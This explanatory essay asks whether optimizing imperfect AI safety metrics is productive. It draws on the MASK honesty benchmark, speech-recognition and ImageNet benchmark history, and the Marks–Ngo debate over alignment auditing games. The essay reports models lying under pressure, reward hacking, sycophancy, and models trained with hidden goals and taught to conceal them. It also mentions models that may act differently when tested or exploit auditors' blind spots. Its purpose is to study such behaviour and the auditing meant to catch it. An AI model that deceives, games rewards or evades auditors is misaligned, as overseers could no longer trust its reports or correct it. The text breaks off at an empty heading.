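# Is it productive to hill-climb on imperfect AI safety metrics?

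## What does it mean to hill-climb on a safety metric?

AI safety researchers try to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, whether it comes from people who misuse AI systems or from systems that act against their developers' wishes. To tell whether a new technique has made a system safer, they need something to measure. A safety metric turns a system's observed behavior into a number, such as the share of dangerous requests it refuses. Researchers hill-climb on a metric when they change a method, measure again, keep the change if the number improved, and repeat.

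Hill-climbing is a simple search procedure from computer science. If every possible method is a point on a landscape and its height is its score, the searcher always steps uphill. The procedure is attractive because it requires no theory of why some methods score higher than others, but this also makes the outcome depend heavily on what the score measures.

AI safety researchers want to lower the risk of serious harm from AI systems, but they can't measure that target directly. They instead hill-climb on proxy metrics, which are measurable scores that stand in for the target. Proxies are common in machine learning. Marks (2025), in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, gives the example of neural network architecture design. Researchers in that field want networks that learn rich representations efficiently, but they measure perplexity, which falls as a model gets better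 at predicting text. Marks thinks they can mostly treat lower perplexity as the goal itself without causing problems. Safety researchers disagree about whether any of their own metrics deserves similar trust, or could come to deserve it.

### A running example: the MASK benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks together with a metric for scoring the results. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduced MASK, short for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge, which recurs in safety work. It tests how often a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok) lies. The paper defines a lie as a statement that differs from the model's own belief, made with the intent that someone accept it as true. A factual quiz cannot measure lying, because a wrong answer may come from ignorance.

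Each item in MASK concerns a proposition with a checkable answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020 (11.4%). The testers ask the model about it three times in neutral terms, and for yes-or-no propositions they add two indirect questions. If the answers agree, they treat the shared answer as the model's belief. Separately, they give the model a "pressure prompt", a request that makes the truth inconvenient, such as one for a press statement on behalf of someone who would benefit from a different figure. A second language model extracts the value stated in each reply, and a program compares the value given under pressure with the model's belief. If they differ, the reply to the pressure prompt counts as a lie. P(Lie) is the share of items on which the model lied, and the honesty score is 1 − P(Lie).

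In March 2025 Ren and colleagues published MASK lie rates for ten well-known models of the time, from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. The honesty score is the share of items on which a model did not lie, so it includes items where the model dodged the question under pressure or its neutral answers were inconsistent. No model that the team charted was openly honest on more than 46% of items, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet's honesty score of 73.4% must include at least 27 points of evasion, refusal or inconsistent neutral answers. A developer could raise the score further by teaching a model to dodge more often, but few people would call that honesty. MASK also leaves out lies of omission, in which a speaker misleads by withholding something true. The automated grading is also approximate, and it matched the team's hand labels for 150 examples 86.4% of the time.

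Small changes to a metric can matter as much as changes to a model. The AI developer xAI reported MASK dishonesty rates between 43% and 49% for its models in 2025. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports rates of 0.67% for Grok 4.5 and 1.90% for Grok 4.6, but xAI had meanwhile changed the grading so that answers in which the model is obviously playing a role no longer count as lies. We can't tell from these figures alone how much of the fall came from more honest models and how much from the new rule. This problem is common. According to NIST, the US standards institute, many AI evaluators do not state precisely what they have measured, let alone whether the measurement is valid.

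### Climbing, and measuring the climb

Ren and colleagues illustrate a single step of hill-climbing with their tests of two ways to make older models more honest. They tried a standing instruction to be honest and truthful, and a training procedure that pushed the model's internal activations toward the pattern that honest prompts produce. On the smaller of two Llama 2 models, the instruction raised the honesty score by 12.2 points and the training raised it by 6.6. On the larger model, the instruction raised it by 8.8 points and the training by 13.1. Someone hill-climbing only on the smaller model would have kept the instruction and dropped the training, even though the training worked better on the larger model.

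People have climbed scores like this by hand for decades, and AI agents can now do it too. Chen, Wen and Kirchner describe one such system in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Its agents run on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and work in teams of five on one unwanted behavior at a time, such as deception or flattery of the user's opinions. Each agent reads what its teammates have tried and proposes a training method. It then trains a small language model for about 30 minutes on one processor and sends the result to a separate evaluator, which returns a score for the team's leaderboard. The agents repeat this for up to 48 hours or until the scores level off. Across all runs, they proposed 1,601 methods. At that pace, agents have many more chances to exploit a flaw in the metric than a few human researchers would.

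Raw gains are hard to compare between benchmarks, because a model that starts near the top has little left to win. Chen and colleagues therefore report the share of the available improvement that a method achieves, or headroom closed:

headroom closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The baseline is the model's score before the method is applied, the optimum is the best score the metric allows, and the headroom is the gap between them. Suppose a new training method raises a model's honesty score from 0.40 to 0.70, and the optimum is 1. The method gained 0.30 out of a possible 0.60, so it closed half of the headroom. The same gain from a baseline of 0.60 would have closed three quarters of it. A fraction of 0 means the score didn't change, and a negative fraction means the method made it worse.

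When the agents hill-climb on several scores at once, Chen and colleagues take the geometric mean of the fractions of headroom closed, which is the nth root of the product of n fractions. If a method closes half the headroom on two benchmarks and none on a third, an ordinary average gives 0.33, but the geometric mean gives 0, so an agent can't make progress by sacrificing one benchmark to the others.

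The optimum in the formula is the best possible score on the metric, and a model could reach it without fully having the safety property that the metric targets. A model with a perfect score on MASK would tell no lies on MASK's items, but it might still mislead by omission or lie in situations unlike any in the benchmark.

Hill-climbing can also lead to overfitting, where a method fits the quirks of a particular test without changing the behavior the test is supposed to reveal. The usual defense is a held-out test, one that nobody used while improving the method. Ren and colleagues released 1,000 of their examples and kept 500 private. Private examples will expose a model that has memorized the public ones, but they are less useful against a model that has learned to recognize the style of the whole collection, since they share that style. A held-out benchmark from another source is a harder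 test. In Chen and colleagues' deception experiment, the agents hill-climbed on three parts of MASK, and the team then scored the results on DeceptionBench, a benchmark that the agents never saw and that uses a different framing.

A test can lose its held-out status without anyone training on it. From the leading methods for each unwanted behavior, Chen and colleagues picked the one with the best held-out score for further trials. The held-out benchmark was then no longer a neutral check on that choice, so they used Petri, a behavioral audit in which one AI model invents new scenarios and an AI judge rates the tested model's conduct.

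### Three uses of a score

Researchers can use a safety score to decide which ideas to pursue. A team tries several techniques and puts its effort into the ones that raise the score. If many teams use the same score, it can influence what a whole field works on. Chen and colleagues use scores this way when they train many small models to learn which methods work.

Developers also use scores when they train a model for release or choose between versions of it. According to the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), xAI trained Grok 4.1 to be honest and checked the result on MASK. The dishonesty rate was 0.49 for the version that reasons before it answers and 0.46 for the version that responds directly. The only baseline available is the older Grok 4, which had a rate of 0.43, so the reasoning version's rate was about 14% higher. xAI writes that the honesty training reduced lying, and it may well have,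 but this can't be checked because the card gives no rate for Grok 4.1 without that training.

A safety metric can also help decide whether a model is released. In its risk management framework of August 2025, xAI (2025) required a model's dishonesty rate on MASK to be below 50% for deployment. Both versions of Grok 4.1 meet that condition, one of them by a single percentage point, and so would eight of the ten models in Ren and colleagues' table. A threshold like this gives a developer no reason to improve once the model has passed. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, also objected that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk". This objection is about the distance between proxy and target, and it would hold even if MASK counted lies perfectly. In its framework of June 2026, xAI (2026) still required evaluations before public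 release, but described the final decision as an overall judgment that also considers how reliable the evaluation methods were.

Whether hill-climbing is productive is mainly a question about using metrics for research, which can tolerate more error than release decisions can. A misleading research score wastes effort, possibly years of it, but researchers can notice and switch to another score. A misleading release threshold can lead a developer to release a dangerous model to the public. So a metric might be good enough to sort promising ideas from poor ones and still be far too weak to certify a product. The uses also interfere with one another, because once a developer has trained a model to do well on a score, a good result on that score is weaker evidence that the model is safe to release.

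### What "productive" can mean

In the weakest sense, hill-climbing on a safety metric means raising its score. Enough attempts will usually do this, but a higher score alone is little evidence of real improvement, because the best of several hundred noisy results will look good partly by luck.

In a more useful sense, hill-climbing succeeds when the method also works outside the metric it was developed on. A technique that lowers lying on MASK should also lower it on tests that nobody optimized for, in long conversations and on larger models. Researchers can check this with held-out benchmarks and audits, though these take additional resources.

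Productive work can also improve understanding. Researchers might learn why a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, and use that to predict when another model will. Understanding and the score may not improve together. An agent may find a recipe that raises the score without anyone understanding why, and researchers may learn a good deal from an experiment that fails to raise it.

Most people in the field ultimately want to reduce the risk of catastrophe, but they define catastrophe differently. For misuse, xAI's 2025 framework set the threshold at more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. Others mean a loss of human control over AI systems, which could be far worse.

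No one can measure that last quantity directly. Insurers estimate the risk of house fires by counting past fires, but there is no series of past AI catastrophes to count, and no acceptable experiment would produce one. The most concerning systems are more capable than those now available for testing, and they may fail in different ways. xAI acknowledges in its 2026 framework that the probabilities of particular loss-of-control scenarios are difficult to predict directly. Even a realistic trial might mislead, because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently, a possibility xAI raised in 2025. Researchers can only measure something related, such as lying under pressure, and argue that it bears on the larger risk. Chen and colleagues call their own evaluations "only proxies for deployment misalignment", meaning unwanted conduct by models in actual use.

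Two researchers, Marks and Richard Ngo, argued the opposing views in an exchange under Marks's essay in August 2025. Marks holds that alignment research, the part of AI safety that tries to make systems behave as their developers intend, suffers because it has no trusted measure of progress. He proposes to measure progress by how often AI agents succeed at finding flaws in models on a shared set of test cases. Common tasks with agreed scores once played a similar role in speech recognition research. Ngo replied that a researcher's job is to understand misalignment better than anyone else does, and that the nature of the problem means proxies designed by other people will be bad. He thinks bad metrics are worse than none because they mislead people. Marks agrees that bad metrics are worse than none, so they still disagree about whether anyone can yet build a metric good enough to hill-climb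 on.

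## Why did shared scores speed up speech recognition and machine learning?

Marks's proposal for alignment research has a precedent. Speech recognition researchers had no trusted measure of progress in the 1960s and 1970s. They adopted one in the late 1980s, and their field advanced faster. Machine learning researchers came to work in much the same way.

### How a funding problem changed a research method

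US agencies funded a lot of early work on machine translation and speech recognition, then lost confidence in both. In 1966 a committee led by the Bell Labs engineer John Pierce, known as ALPAC, reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and most of its funding ended. In 1969 Pierce criticized speech recognition research in a letter to an acoustics journal. He wrote that a typical researcher built an elaborate system, saw it fail for obscure reasons and learned nothing certain from it. He also thought the field attracted money through glamour and deceit.

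Pierce objected partly to the field's methods. If each group chooses its own recordings and reports its own results, a funder can't tell a better recognizer from an easier set of recordings. Charles Wayne, a program manager at DARPA, the US military's research agency, faced similar distrust in the mid-1980s, when AI researchers had again promised more than they delivered. According to *Datasets*, a chapter of an online textbook, he enlisted the US standards institute (now NIST) to create shared collections of speech, and he graded his program by how well systems recognized them. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, write that nobody in America could have funded any other sort of program at the time. The linguist Mark Liberman recalled in a 2011 abstract for the AAAS, a US scientific association, that the tests began as protection against fraud. Their value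 for exploring problems and sharing results became clear only later.

The first tests were barely comparable. *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures* (Pallett, 1988), written at the standards institute, describes them. In March 1987 the company BBN reported results on 100 sentences from four speakers, and about a month later Carnegie Mellon University reported results on 100 different sentences from ten speakers. The laboratories also used their own scoring programs and spellings. BBN's system wrote "San Diego" as two words where the official list had one, and Carnegie Mellon's sometimes wrote "CITRUS-1" for one pronunciation of "citrus". The institute wrote a single scoring program, borrowing from the laboratories' versions, and required a single word list. For the June 1988 tests, it chose 300 sentences from 12 speakers for every kind of system.

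By then the program had most of the parts of what the statistician David Donoho, borrowing a name from Liberman, calls the common task framework. In *50 Years of Data Science*, he considers it the crucial and underrated reason for the success of predictive modeling. The framework requires public training data with a correct label for each example, enrolled competitors who all try to infer a rule that predicts the labels, and a referee who runs each rule on test data that the competitors cannot see. DARPA's early version relied more on trust, because the institute sent the laboratories previously unused sentences along with the scoring program, and they ran the tests themselves.

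### Word error rate

The agreed score was word error rate. A program lines up the system's transcript with a correct transcript of the same recording. It then counts the substitutions (S), where the system wrote a wrong word, the deletions (D), where it missed a word, and the insertions (I), where it added one. If the correct transcript has N words, then

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

TIMIT, a speech collection that DARPA paid for, includes the sentence "She had your dark suit in greasy wash water all year". If a recognizer returns "she had a dark suit greasy wash water all the year", it has substituted "a" for "your", deleted "in" and inserted "the". Three errors against 11 words give a word error rate of 27.3%. The recognizer also got nine of the 11 words right, or 81.8%. The two percentages add up to more than 100% because the inserted word counts as an error but isn't one of the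 original 11 words.

Insertions can push the error rate above 100%. In October 1987, systems that ran without a grammar to limit which words could follow each other got only about a fifth of the words right. Their typical error rates were 78% for substitutions, 75% for insertions and 1.5% for deletions, for a total of 154.5%.

The people who used word error rate knew it was imperfect. It counts every word equally, so dropping "not" is no worse than dropping "the". The scoring program also partly guesses how the recognizer's transcript lines up with the correct one. It chooses the alignment with the lowest total penalty, and one substitution carries a smaller penalty than a deletion plus an insertion, so on a bad transcript it counts many deletions and insertions as substitutions. Pallett describes a simulation by Hunt in which the program reported a deletion rate of 0.16% for a very poor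 recognizer whose true rate was 26.9%. For a simulated recognizer about as good as the best of 1987, it reported an insertion rate of 2.46%, close to the true 2.54%. This miscounting was therefore worst for systems that nobody was likely to choose.

Program managers made the task harder as the systems improved. In 1987 people read prepared sentences from a vocabulary of about 1,000 words, and the best systems had a word error rate of roughly 6.5%. From about 1992 speakers read newspaper text, with a far larger vocabulary. In 1995 the organizers tried recordings of a radio business program, and the lowest error rate rose to 27%. By 1998 the best system had an error rate of 13.5% on broadcast news, but the recordings were different from those used in 1995, so this is only a rough measure of three years' progress. The best 1998 system took about 2,000 times the length of the recording to produce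 its transcript. When the organizers limited systems to ten times the length of the recording, the lowest error rate was 16.1%.

### What researchers gained from a common score

Shared scores helped most directly by making comparisons easy. *Datasets* reprints Kenneth Church's recollection that researchers who had at first objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour. Church credits Wayne's program with making hill-climbing possible. Hourly tests were practical because, once the recordings and the scoring program existed, another run took little more than computer time. The 1987 tests also included "live talkers", who visited the laboratories and spoke into a microphone, but these took so much effort that the organizers dropped them in 1988.

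A referee also helped keep researchers from fooling themselves. Before the June 1988 test, several of them noticed that eight of the 12 test speakers also appeared in another part of the speech collection, which a laboratory might have used for training. They agreed on a standard training set of 72 other speakers. Ten years later, IBM's system had the lowest error rate in the broadcast news test, but NIST's significance test found no significant difference between it and a French system or one from Cambridge. Without the significance test, IBM's rivals might have spent a year copying features that made no difference.

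Shared scores helped small improvements accumulate. The best-known example is ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs used in a yearly computer vision competition from 2010 to 2017. Systems competed to sort images into 1,000 categories. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet beat the previous best result by about nine percentage points. Its designers had combined several changes, including training on graphics processors, adding altered copies of the training images, and using dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Each change added at most about two points. Improvements of that size are hard to recognize unless everyone measures them on the same images.

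Sometimes a leaderboard drew attention to an existing idea. In 1998, researchers proposed recommending movies with matrix factorization, which predicts a viewer's ratings from a few hidden traits of viewers and films. Few people realized how good it was until a contestant using the name Simon Funk made it famous during the Netflix Prize, a 2006–2009 contest to predict film ratings.

Funk's success also shows how open such contests were. The Netflix Prize drew 5,169 teams, and contestants did not need a reputation or a laboratory. In 1987 David Aha, a doctoral student, started what became the UCI Machine Learning Repository, which let anyone download a dataset and compare results with earlier work. Liberman suggested that lower barriers to entry and faster communication may have been the most important effects of DARPA's tests. If so, much of the benefit came from having a common task, and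 the exact choice of score mattered less.

Funders could also follow a falling error rate without judging the science. Church called Wayne's program "glamour-and-deceit-proof", a reply to Pierce's complaint in almost the same words.

It is harder to say how much of the progress the scores caused. *Research Developments and Directions in Speech Recognition and Understanding, Part 1* (Baker, Deng and colleagues, 2009) calls shared recordings and rigorous benchmark tests critical, but also credits the falling cost of computing. It adds that the simplest way to improve a recognizer is to give it more training data suited to its task. AAAI, an association of AI researchers, also lists strong multiyear funding and rapidly growing computer power in its preview of Liberman and Wayne's own history. No comparable field got the money, data and computers without the scores, so nobody can separate the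 causes cleanly. The framework also brought in some of the money and much of the data, so it probably deserves part of the credit for the progress they produced.

### Did the gains survive on new data?

Statisticians had good reason to expect this way of working to fail. When researchers repeatedly use a test set to choose between methods, it is no longer held out, and the methods may overfit to it. This problem is called adaptive overfitting. From 1973 on, textbooks warned against reusing test data this way, and one advised researchers to keep the data in a vault until the end of the analysis. Machine learning researchers instead put their test sets on the internet and evaluated methods on the popular ones tens of thousands of times.

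In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked whether repeated use of the same test sets had made reported scores misleading. They built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller collection of tiny images, by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and paid online workers to confirm the labels under nearly the same instructions. They then tested a decade's worth of published models on the new images.

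Every model's accuracy fell, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model's drop was equivalent to losing about five years of progress, but the ranking of the models hardly changed.

| Model | Accuracy on original ImageNet test | Accuracy on new test | Rank, original and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 and 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 and 1 |
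| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 and 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 and 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 and 64 |

To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the change in error into three parts. Write L(S) for a model's error on the old test set and L(S′) for its error on the new one. Write L(D) and L(D′) for the errors it would have on unlimited supplies of images like the old ones and like the new ones. Then

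L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

The first bracket is the effect of adapting to the old test set, the second is the effect of any systematic difference between the old and new images, and the third is chance. With 10,000 new images, chance can explain only about one point. Later models lost less accuracy than early ones. If adaptation were the main cause, they should have lost more, because their designers had more test results to learn from. On ImageNet, new accuracy was roughly 1.11 times old accuracy minus 20.2 points, so a one-point gain on the old test went with a gain of slightly more than one point on the new one. On CIFAR-10, it went with a gain of about 1.7 points.

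Recht and colleagues made three versions of their new ImageNet test set to look for faults in the original. The versions all had correct labels but differed in how often workers had picked the images as examples of their categories. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set for the version with the most similar selection rates, and 2.1 points higher for the version with the images that workers picked most often. This detail of data collection therefore changed accuracy by about as much as the whole spread among the neural networks designed after AlexNet. If every laboratory had collected its own test images, even with great care, comparisons between their results would have been nearly worthless. The experiment is some of the best evidence for using a common test set.

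The researchers suggest two possible reasons for so little overfitting but don't choose between them. The community may have used the test set in restricted ways that limited how much anyone could learn about its quirks. Or the usual training methods may produce networks so alike that few could do well on the test set by luck. The experiment also could not rule out a form of overfitting that hurts every model by the same amount.

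Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) tested a much larger change in *ImageNot*, building a dataset as large as ImageNet but otherwise as different from it as they could make it. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, with similar relative gains over their predecessors. In his essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt concludes that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks. Accuracy figures don't carry over even between similar datasets.

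A test that ranks systems correctly is nearly enough for hill-climbing, because a researcher deciding whether to keep a change only needs to know which of two versions is better. The same test is much less useful to a regulator or developer who needs to know how often a system will fail.

Rankings also have limits. Models that score higher on ImageNet don't consistently do better on every practical dataset. According to *Position* (2025), a paper that argues against testing AI with exams designed for people, rankings are stable only when all the models trained on the same data. Language models don't meet this condition, since developers train them on huge collections of web text that outsiders cannot inspect. A weaker model may score higher because it has seen more material like the test. Hardt proposes giving every model the same additional training on the task before comparing them.

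Language model developers also tend to combine many tasks into a single ranking, which creates problems familiar from voting systems. Hardt notes in his essay that adding a few weak models to such a benchmark can change the order of the top ones. Making a benchmark harder whenever models improve is not a sure fix either. In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, his group reports proving that progress can stall after a few rounds if researchers keep adding examples chosen to defeat the current model. Hardt admits that the past success of benchmarks is more an observation in hindsight than a scientific lesson, and his book of the same name, Hardt (2026), attempts to supply the missing theory.

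### Can a shared score trap a field?

"Towards increasing speech recognition error rates" (Bourlard, Hermansky and Morgan, 1996) argued that researchers had tuned the leading systems for so many years that almost any really new approach would have a higher error rate at first. A field that keeps only the changes that lower the error rate will drop such approaches before anyone has tuned them. In hill-climbing terms, the field has reached a local optimum, the top of a small hill from which every route to a higher one begins with a descent.

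The later history of speech recognition gives this some support. The dominant approach was the hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a sequence of unseen states that produce sounds with certain probabilities. Speech researchers adopted it in the early 1970s, well before DARPA's tests. In 2009, Baker and colleagues, including Morgan, wrote that it still predominated more than 30 years later. Two decades of shared tests had made the approach far better but had not led researchers to replace it. Hidden Markov models could have been the best option available, but researchers in the field would have seen the same pattern if they were stuck at a local optimum.

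Machine learning has a clearer case. *Datasets* says that interest in neural networks dwindled in the 1990s partly because a rival method, the support vector machine, did about as well on the handwritten-digit benchmarks of the time. On the leaderboard for MNIST, a standard digit benchmark, the best neural network in February 1999 misread 0.7% of the test digits and the best support vector machine 0.8%, a difference of about ten images in 10,000. The scores were accurate, but the task was too easy to reveal a difference between the methods that became obvious on larger problems.

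Defenders of benchmarks can reply that another benchmark ended the neglect. AlexNet's nine-point lead on ImageNet was hard to dismiss, and a claim from its designers alone would have persuaded fewer people. In speech recognition, neural networks, which Bourlard and Morgan had long championed, also won on word error rate in the 2010s. The trap was temporary in both fields. It may still have delayed neural networks by years, though they also needed bigger datasets and faster computers than were available earlier, and nobody knows how much sooner they would have succeeded with more support.

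A field can also deliberately make it easier for new approaches to compete on shared scores. Baker and colleagues had the task of finding research directions that funders had neglected and that might lead to a major shift in approach. They proposed six programs, including one on how the brain processes speech and one to build systems that notice when they hear an unfamiliar word. Each program had measurable goals. The group still wanted scores, but several new ones on which established systems would have less of a head start.

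Other critics object to what a single score leaves out. Some speech and language researchers wanted evaluators to put less weight on narrow performance measures and study the whole task, including the person using the system. An average score can also hide higher error rates for some groups. About 70% of TIMIT's 630 speakers were men and about 92% were white, and early speech recognition systems worked less well for some groups than for others. Hardt lists other criticisms, including that benchmarks encourage gaming and favor large companies, and writes that "All of this is true". His only defense of benchmarks is that competition over them has been the main way machine learning advanced. This is a fair defense of shared scores as a tool for finding better methods, but it doesn't show that the winning systems are good in ways that nobody scored.

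### What the method depended on

People wanted accurate transcripts, and word error rate measured this fairly directly by counting mistakes. Researchers could also test how well the scores carried over to actual use. In 1987 the live talkers got results comparable to those of the recorded speakers. In 1998 NIST examined whether better transcripts made radio news easier to search. The best search system scored 0.567 on a standard measure of retrieval quality with perfect transcripts, and the same research group got 0.508 with transcripts from a speech recognizer. Search quality declined only slowly as word errors increased, and it was most closely related to errors in names. Test scores were still an imperfect guide to ordinary use, where one rule of thumb put error rates at two to four times those in the tests. But researchers could measure this gap because they could observe ordinary use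 directly.

Errors were also easy to spot. Anyone who knew the language could listen to a recording and check the system's transcript against it, and the organizers had a correct transcript before the test began. Image labels were a little less certain, since some ImageNet categories have no exact definition, but people could still look at a photograph and debate its label. When a system scored well for a bad reason, someone had a reasonable chance of noticing.

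The systems being tested had no incentive to deceive the testers, which may not be true in AI safety. A 1988 speech recognizer had no way of distinguishing test sentences from other sentences, and it had no goals that a good score would serve. Its builders did stand to gain from a good score, so the organizers took precautions against them. The organizers held back some recordings for future tests, used different speakers for training and testing, and had a neutral institute write the scoring program.

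## Should alignment research organize itself around agreed numbers?

The organizers of the speech recognition tests had a correct transcript of every recording before a test began. Alignment researchers rarely have an equivalent, because nobody has a complete list of a given AI model's flaws. Marks's August 2025 proposal gets around this by having researchers plant a flaw in a model, then measure how often an auditor who doesn't know about the flaw can find it.

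### The costs of having no number

Marks gives other examples of trusted scores besides perplexity in network design. People who make AI systems run faster measure how much work a system gets through and how long users wait. People who develop reinforcement learning algorithms, which train a model by rewarding good results, try to raise the average reward in standard test environments. Researchers could game these scores, for instance by writing assumptions about the test environments into a reinforcement learning algorithm. Marks thinks this matters little in practice, and that these fields manage without a council of senior researchers ruling on which gains are real.

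He contrasts them with an imagined alignment researcher, Alice, who tries to explain her job to an outsider. She mentions reward hacking, where a model earns a good score in a way its developers didn't intend, and sycophancy, where it flatters the user. But she regards both as test cases for a more general solution. If somebody fixed reward hacking but not sycophancy, she couldn't say whether that was progress without knowing how the fix worked.

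According to Marks, a field without agreed metrics has at least four problems. It struggles to grow, because newcomers don't know what to work on. Its members argue about which approaches deserve more investment, because they can't measure which ones are working. A small group of senior people steers everyone else, though they have limited time, disagree with each other and may be wrong. And researchers can't easily tell whether their projects are going well, so they mostly find out from how the finished paper is received.

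### How an auditing game works

An alignment audit is a search for unwanted behavior or goals in a model. Marks proposes that researchers who work on audits should see their job as building tools that help AI auditors win auditing games. A game has four steps:

1. One team trains a flaw into a model, and usually also trains the model to hide it. The result is a model organism, a model with a known flaw on which others can test their methods.
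2. An auditor who doesn't know the flaw gets access to the model, along with some tools. These might include a chat window, a search engine for the model's training data, or software that reads the model's internal activations.
3. The auditor investigates and submits a description of the flaw.
4. A judge compares the description with the flaw that the first team planted, and records a win or a loss.

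Researchers then play the game many times with a particular tool and many times without it:

gain from a tool = win rate with the tool − win rate without it

In an early game of this kind, human teams audited a model whose hidden goal was to do whatever reward models, the systems that grade a chatbot's answers during training, would rate highly. As Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues recount in *AuditBench* (2026), three of the four teams found the goal. But few people have the skills to take part, and a team can play such a game only once because afterwards it knows the answer.

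AI auditors remove this limit, since researchers can start any number of them from the same blank state. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, a single AI agent won the same game 13% of the time. Agents tended to fixate on their first ideas, so the team ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the win rate to 42%. By adding and removing tools, the team also found that an agent could win only with both a search engine for the training data and interpretability tools, which try to make sense of a model's activations.

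Marks, who worked on the project, considers this comparison of tools its most important result. His example is fuzzing, in which a researcher adds random noise to a model's activations to see whether the model reveals something it would normally suppress. The inventors of fuzzing and similar techniques each designed their own evaluation, so nobody can compare their results. Marks wants each inventor to give the tool to a standard auditor and report how much the auditor improves. He thinks a good result would probably persuade AI companies to use the tool in audits before release.

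### Marks's own caveats

Marks says only that his metric has the right form. In August 2025 there was just one high-quality environment for open-ended audits, and researchers outside Anthropic had no copy of it. He estimated in the comments that the model organism at its center had taken 8 to 12 months of full-time work, although he thought he could now make another of similar quality in 1.5 to 3 months. The model was also unusual because its developers had trained it on documents that more or less stated its goal, so an auditor who found one of these documents would understand most of what there was to discover.

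Anthropic's team had only one environment, so it had to both develop and test the agents there. The team took precautions against contamination, but this is unusually hard to prevent in auditing because most of the work is guessing what might be wrong. Once an auditor suspects, for example, that a model sabotages the training of its successor, checking is fairly easy. A researcher who knows the answer could therefore accidentally give it away with a slight hint in the agent's instructions.

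Marks also worries about relying on planted flaws, because tools developed on them may work much less well on flaws that arise by accident. The advantage of planted flaws is that researchers know what there is to find, so they can count what an auditor misses. With accidental flaws, they can usually check only whether the reported ones are real. Marks suggests also testing auditors on released models whose problems later became public, such as Claude Sonnet 3.7, which engaged in reward hacking, and a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew.

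### Ngo's case against the proposal

Richard Ngo replied under Marks's post that "numbers-go-up science" is an oxymoron. He cites what the historian Thomas Kuhn called revolutionary science, in which researchers replace a field's basic concepts. The old and new concepts can't be measured on a common scale, so a score agreed in advance couldn't capture the progress. Ngo writes that if physicists had organized themselves around a set of numbers after Galileo, they would have lost most of the progress that followed, because they had no idea which numbers would matter. Predicting which puzzles in biology the theory of evolution would solve would have been about as hard as thinking of the theory.

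Ngo considers this especially serious for alignment. He thinks the alignment problem is a big deal because machine learning researchers have pursued higher scores and neglected deep explanations of how AI systems think. If alignment researchers do the same, they will move away from the explanations they ought to contribute.

Ngo then argues that Marks's four costs are signs of a healthy field. Newcomers should be unsure what to work on, because the field is confusing, and artificial confidence would make them worse at finding the truth. Researchers who can't tell which bets are paying off are seeing the situation correctly, and Ngo is happy for junior people to disagree and pursue different bets. Good scientists judge their own work and get constant feedback from experiments, whatever their peers think. A field that advances quickly is also hard to enter, because its concepts have diverged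 from those used outside it. Ngo imagines someone telling Einstein that his thought experiments about riding beams of light are confusing and he should pick a metric for physics theories.

Ngo calls it engineering when people know exactly which numbers they want to improve. He doesn't object to this in cybersecurity, but he thinks engineers won't get far on alignment without a scientific foundation. Until there is one, he wants junior researchers to work on understanding misalignment rather than on other people's proxies, which he expects to mislead them.

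### What still divides them

Marks disputes that measurement and understanding compete. He thinks a good way to prove an insight is to use it to solve a problem nobody else can. In 1945, for example, physicists produced a far bigger explosion per gram than their predecessors would have thought possible. Researchers may find out which problem an insight solves only after they have it, but a problem stated in advance can guide many people, provided it still matters after the field's concepts change.

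He shares Ngo's view that bad metrics are worse than none, and extends it to badly chosen research problems. He says he sometimes complains to researchers who he thinks are pulling the field the wrong way. His post defends one metric, and he asks Ngo for objections to it. Ngo's argument is more general and, if it succeeds, counts against setting the field any concrete problem in advance, with or without a number. Ngo never explains what would go wrong if researchers tried to raise the win rate in auditing games.

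Marks has the stronger argument here, because an auditing game doesn't restrict the theory behind a tool. If someone with an entirely new account of AI cognition builds a tool that finds flaws nobody else can find, the win rate will go up. But a team can plant only flaws that somebody has already described, so auditors could win every game and still miss kinds of misalignment that nobody has thought of. Another commenter under Marks's post said that even a perfect record on planted problems would give little assurance about a new model, because a capable system might exploit the auditors' remaining blind spots.

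Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside made a different case for metrics in 2022. They think researchers have the most influence on problems that are partly structured, and that much work on risks from future AI is too vague to make progress. Nobody knows which systems the risks will come from, so researchers can't use experiments to check whether their work is helping. A new metric gives such a problem some structure and attracts people and money to it. Hendrycks and Woodside therefore count designing metrics among the most valuable things a safety researcher can do.

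They knew about Goodhart's law, which in its original form says that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. They think people overstate the law when they conclude that optimizing any measure must end badly. A measure can hold up, they argue, if researchers keep refining it and other systems monitor for abuse. They and Ngo agree that metrics influence what a field works on, but Ngo sees this as the danger, because a metric that attracts many people to the wrong problem wastes more work than one that everyone ignores.

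### Two doubts about the testbeds

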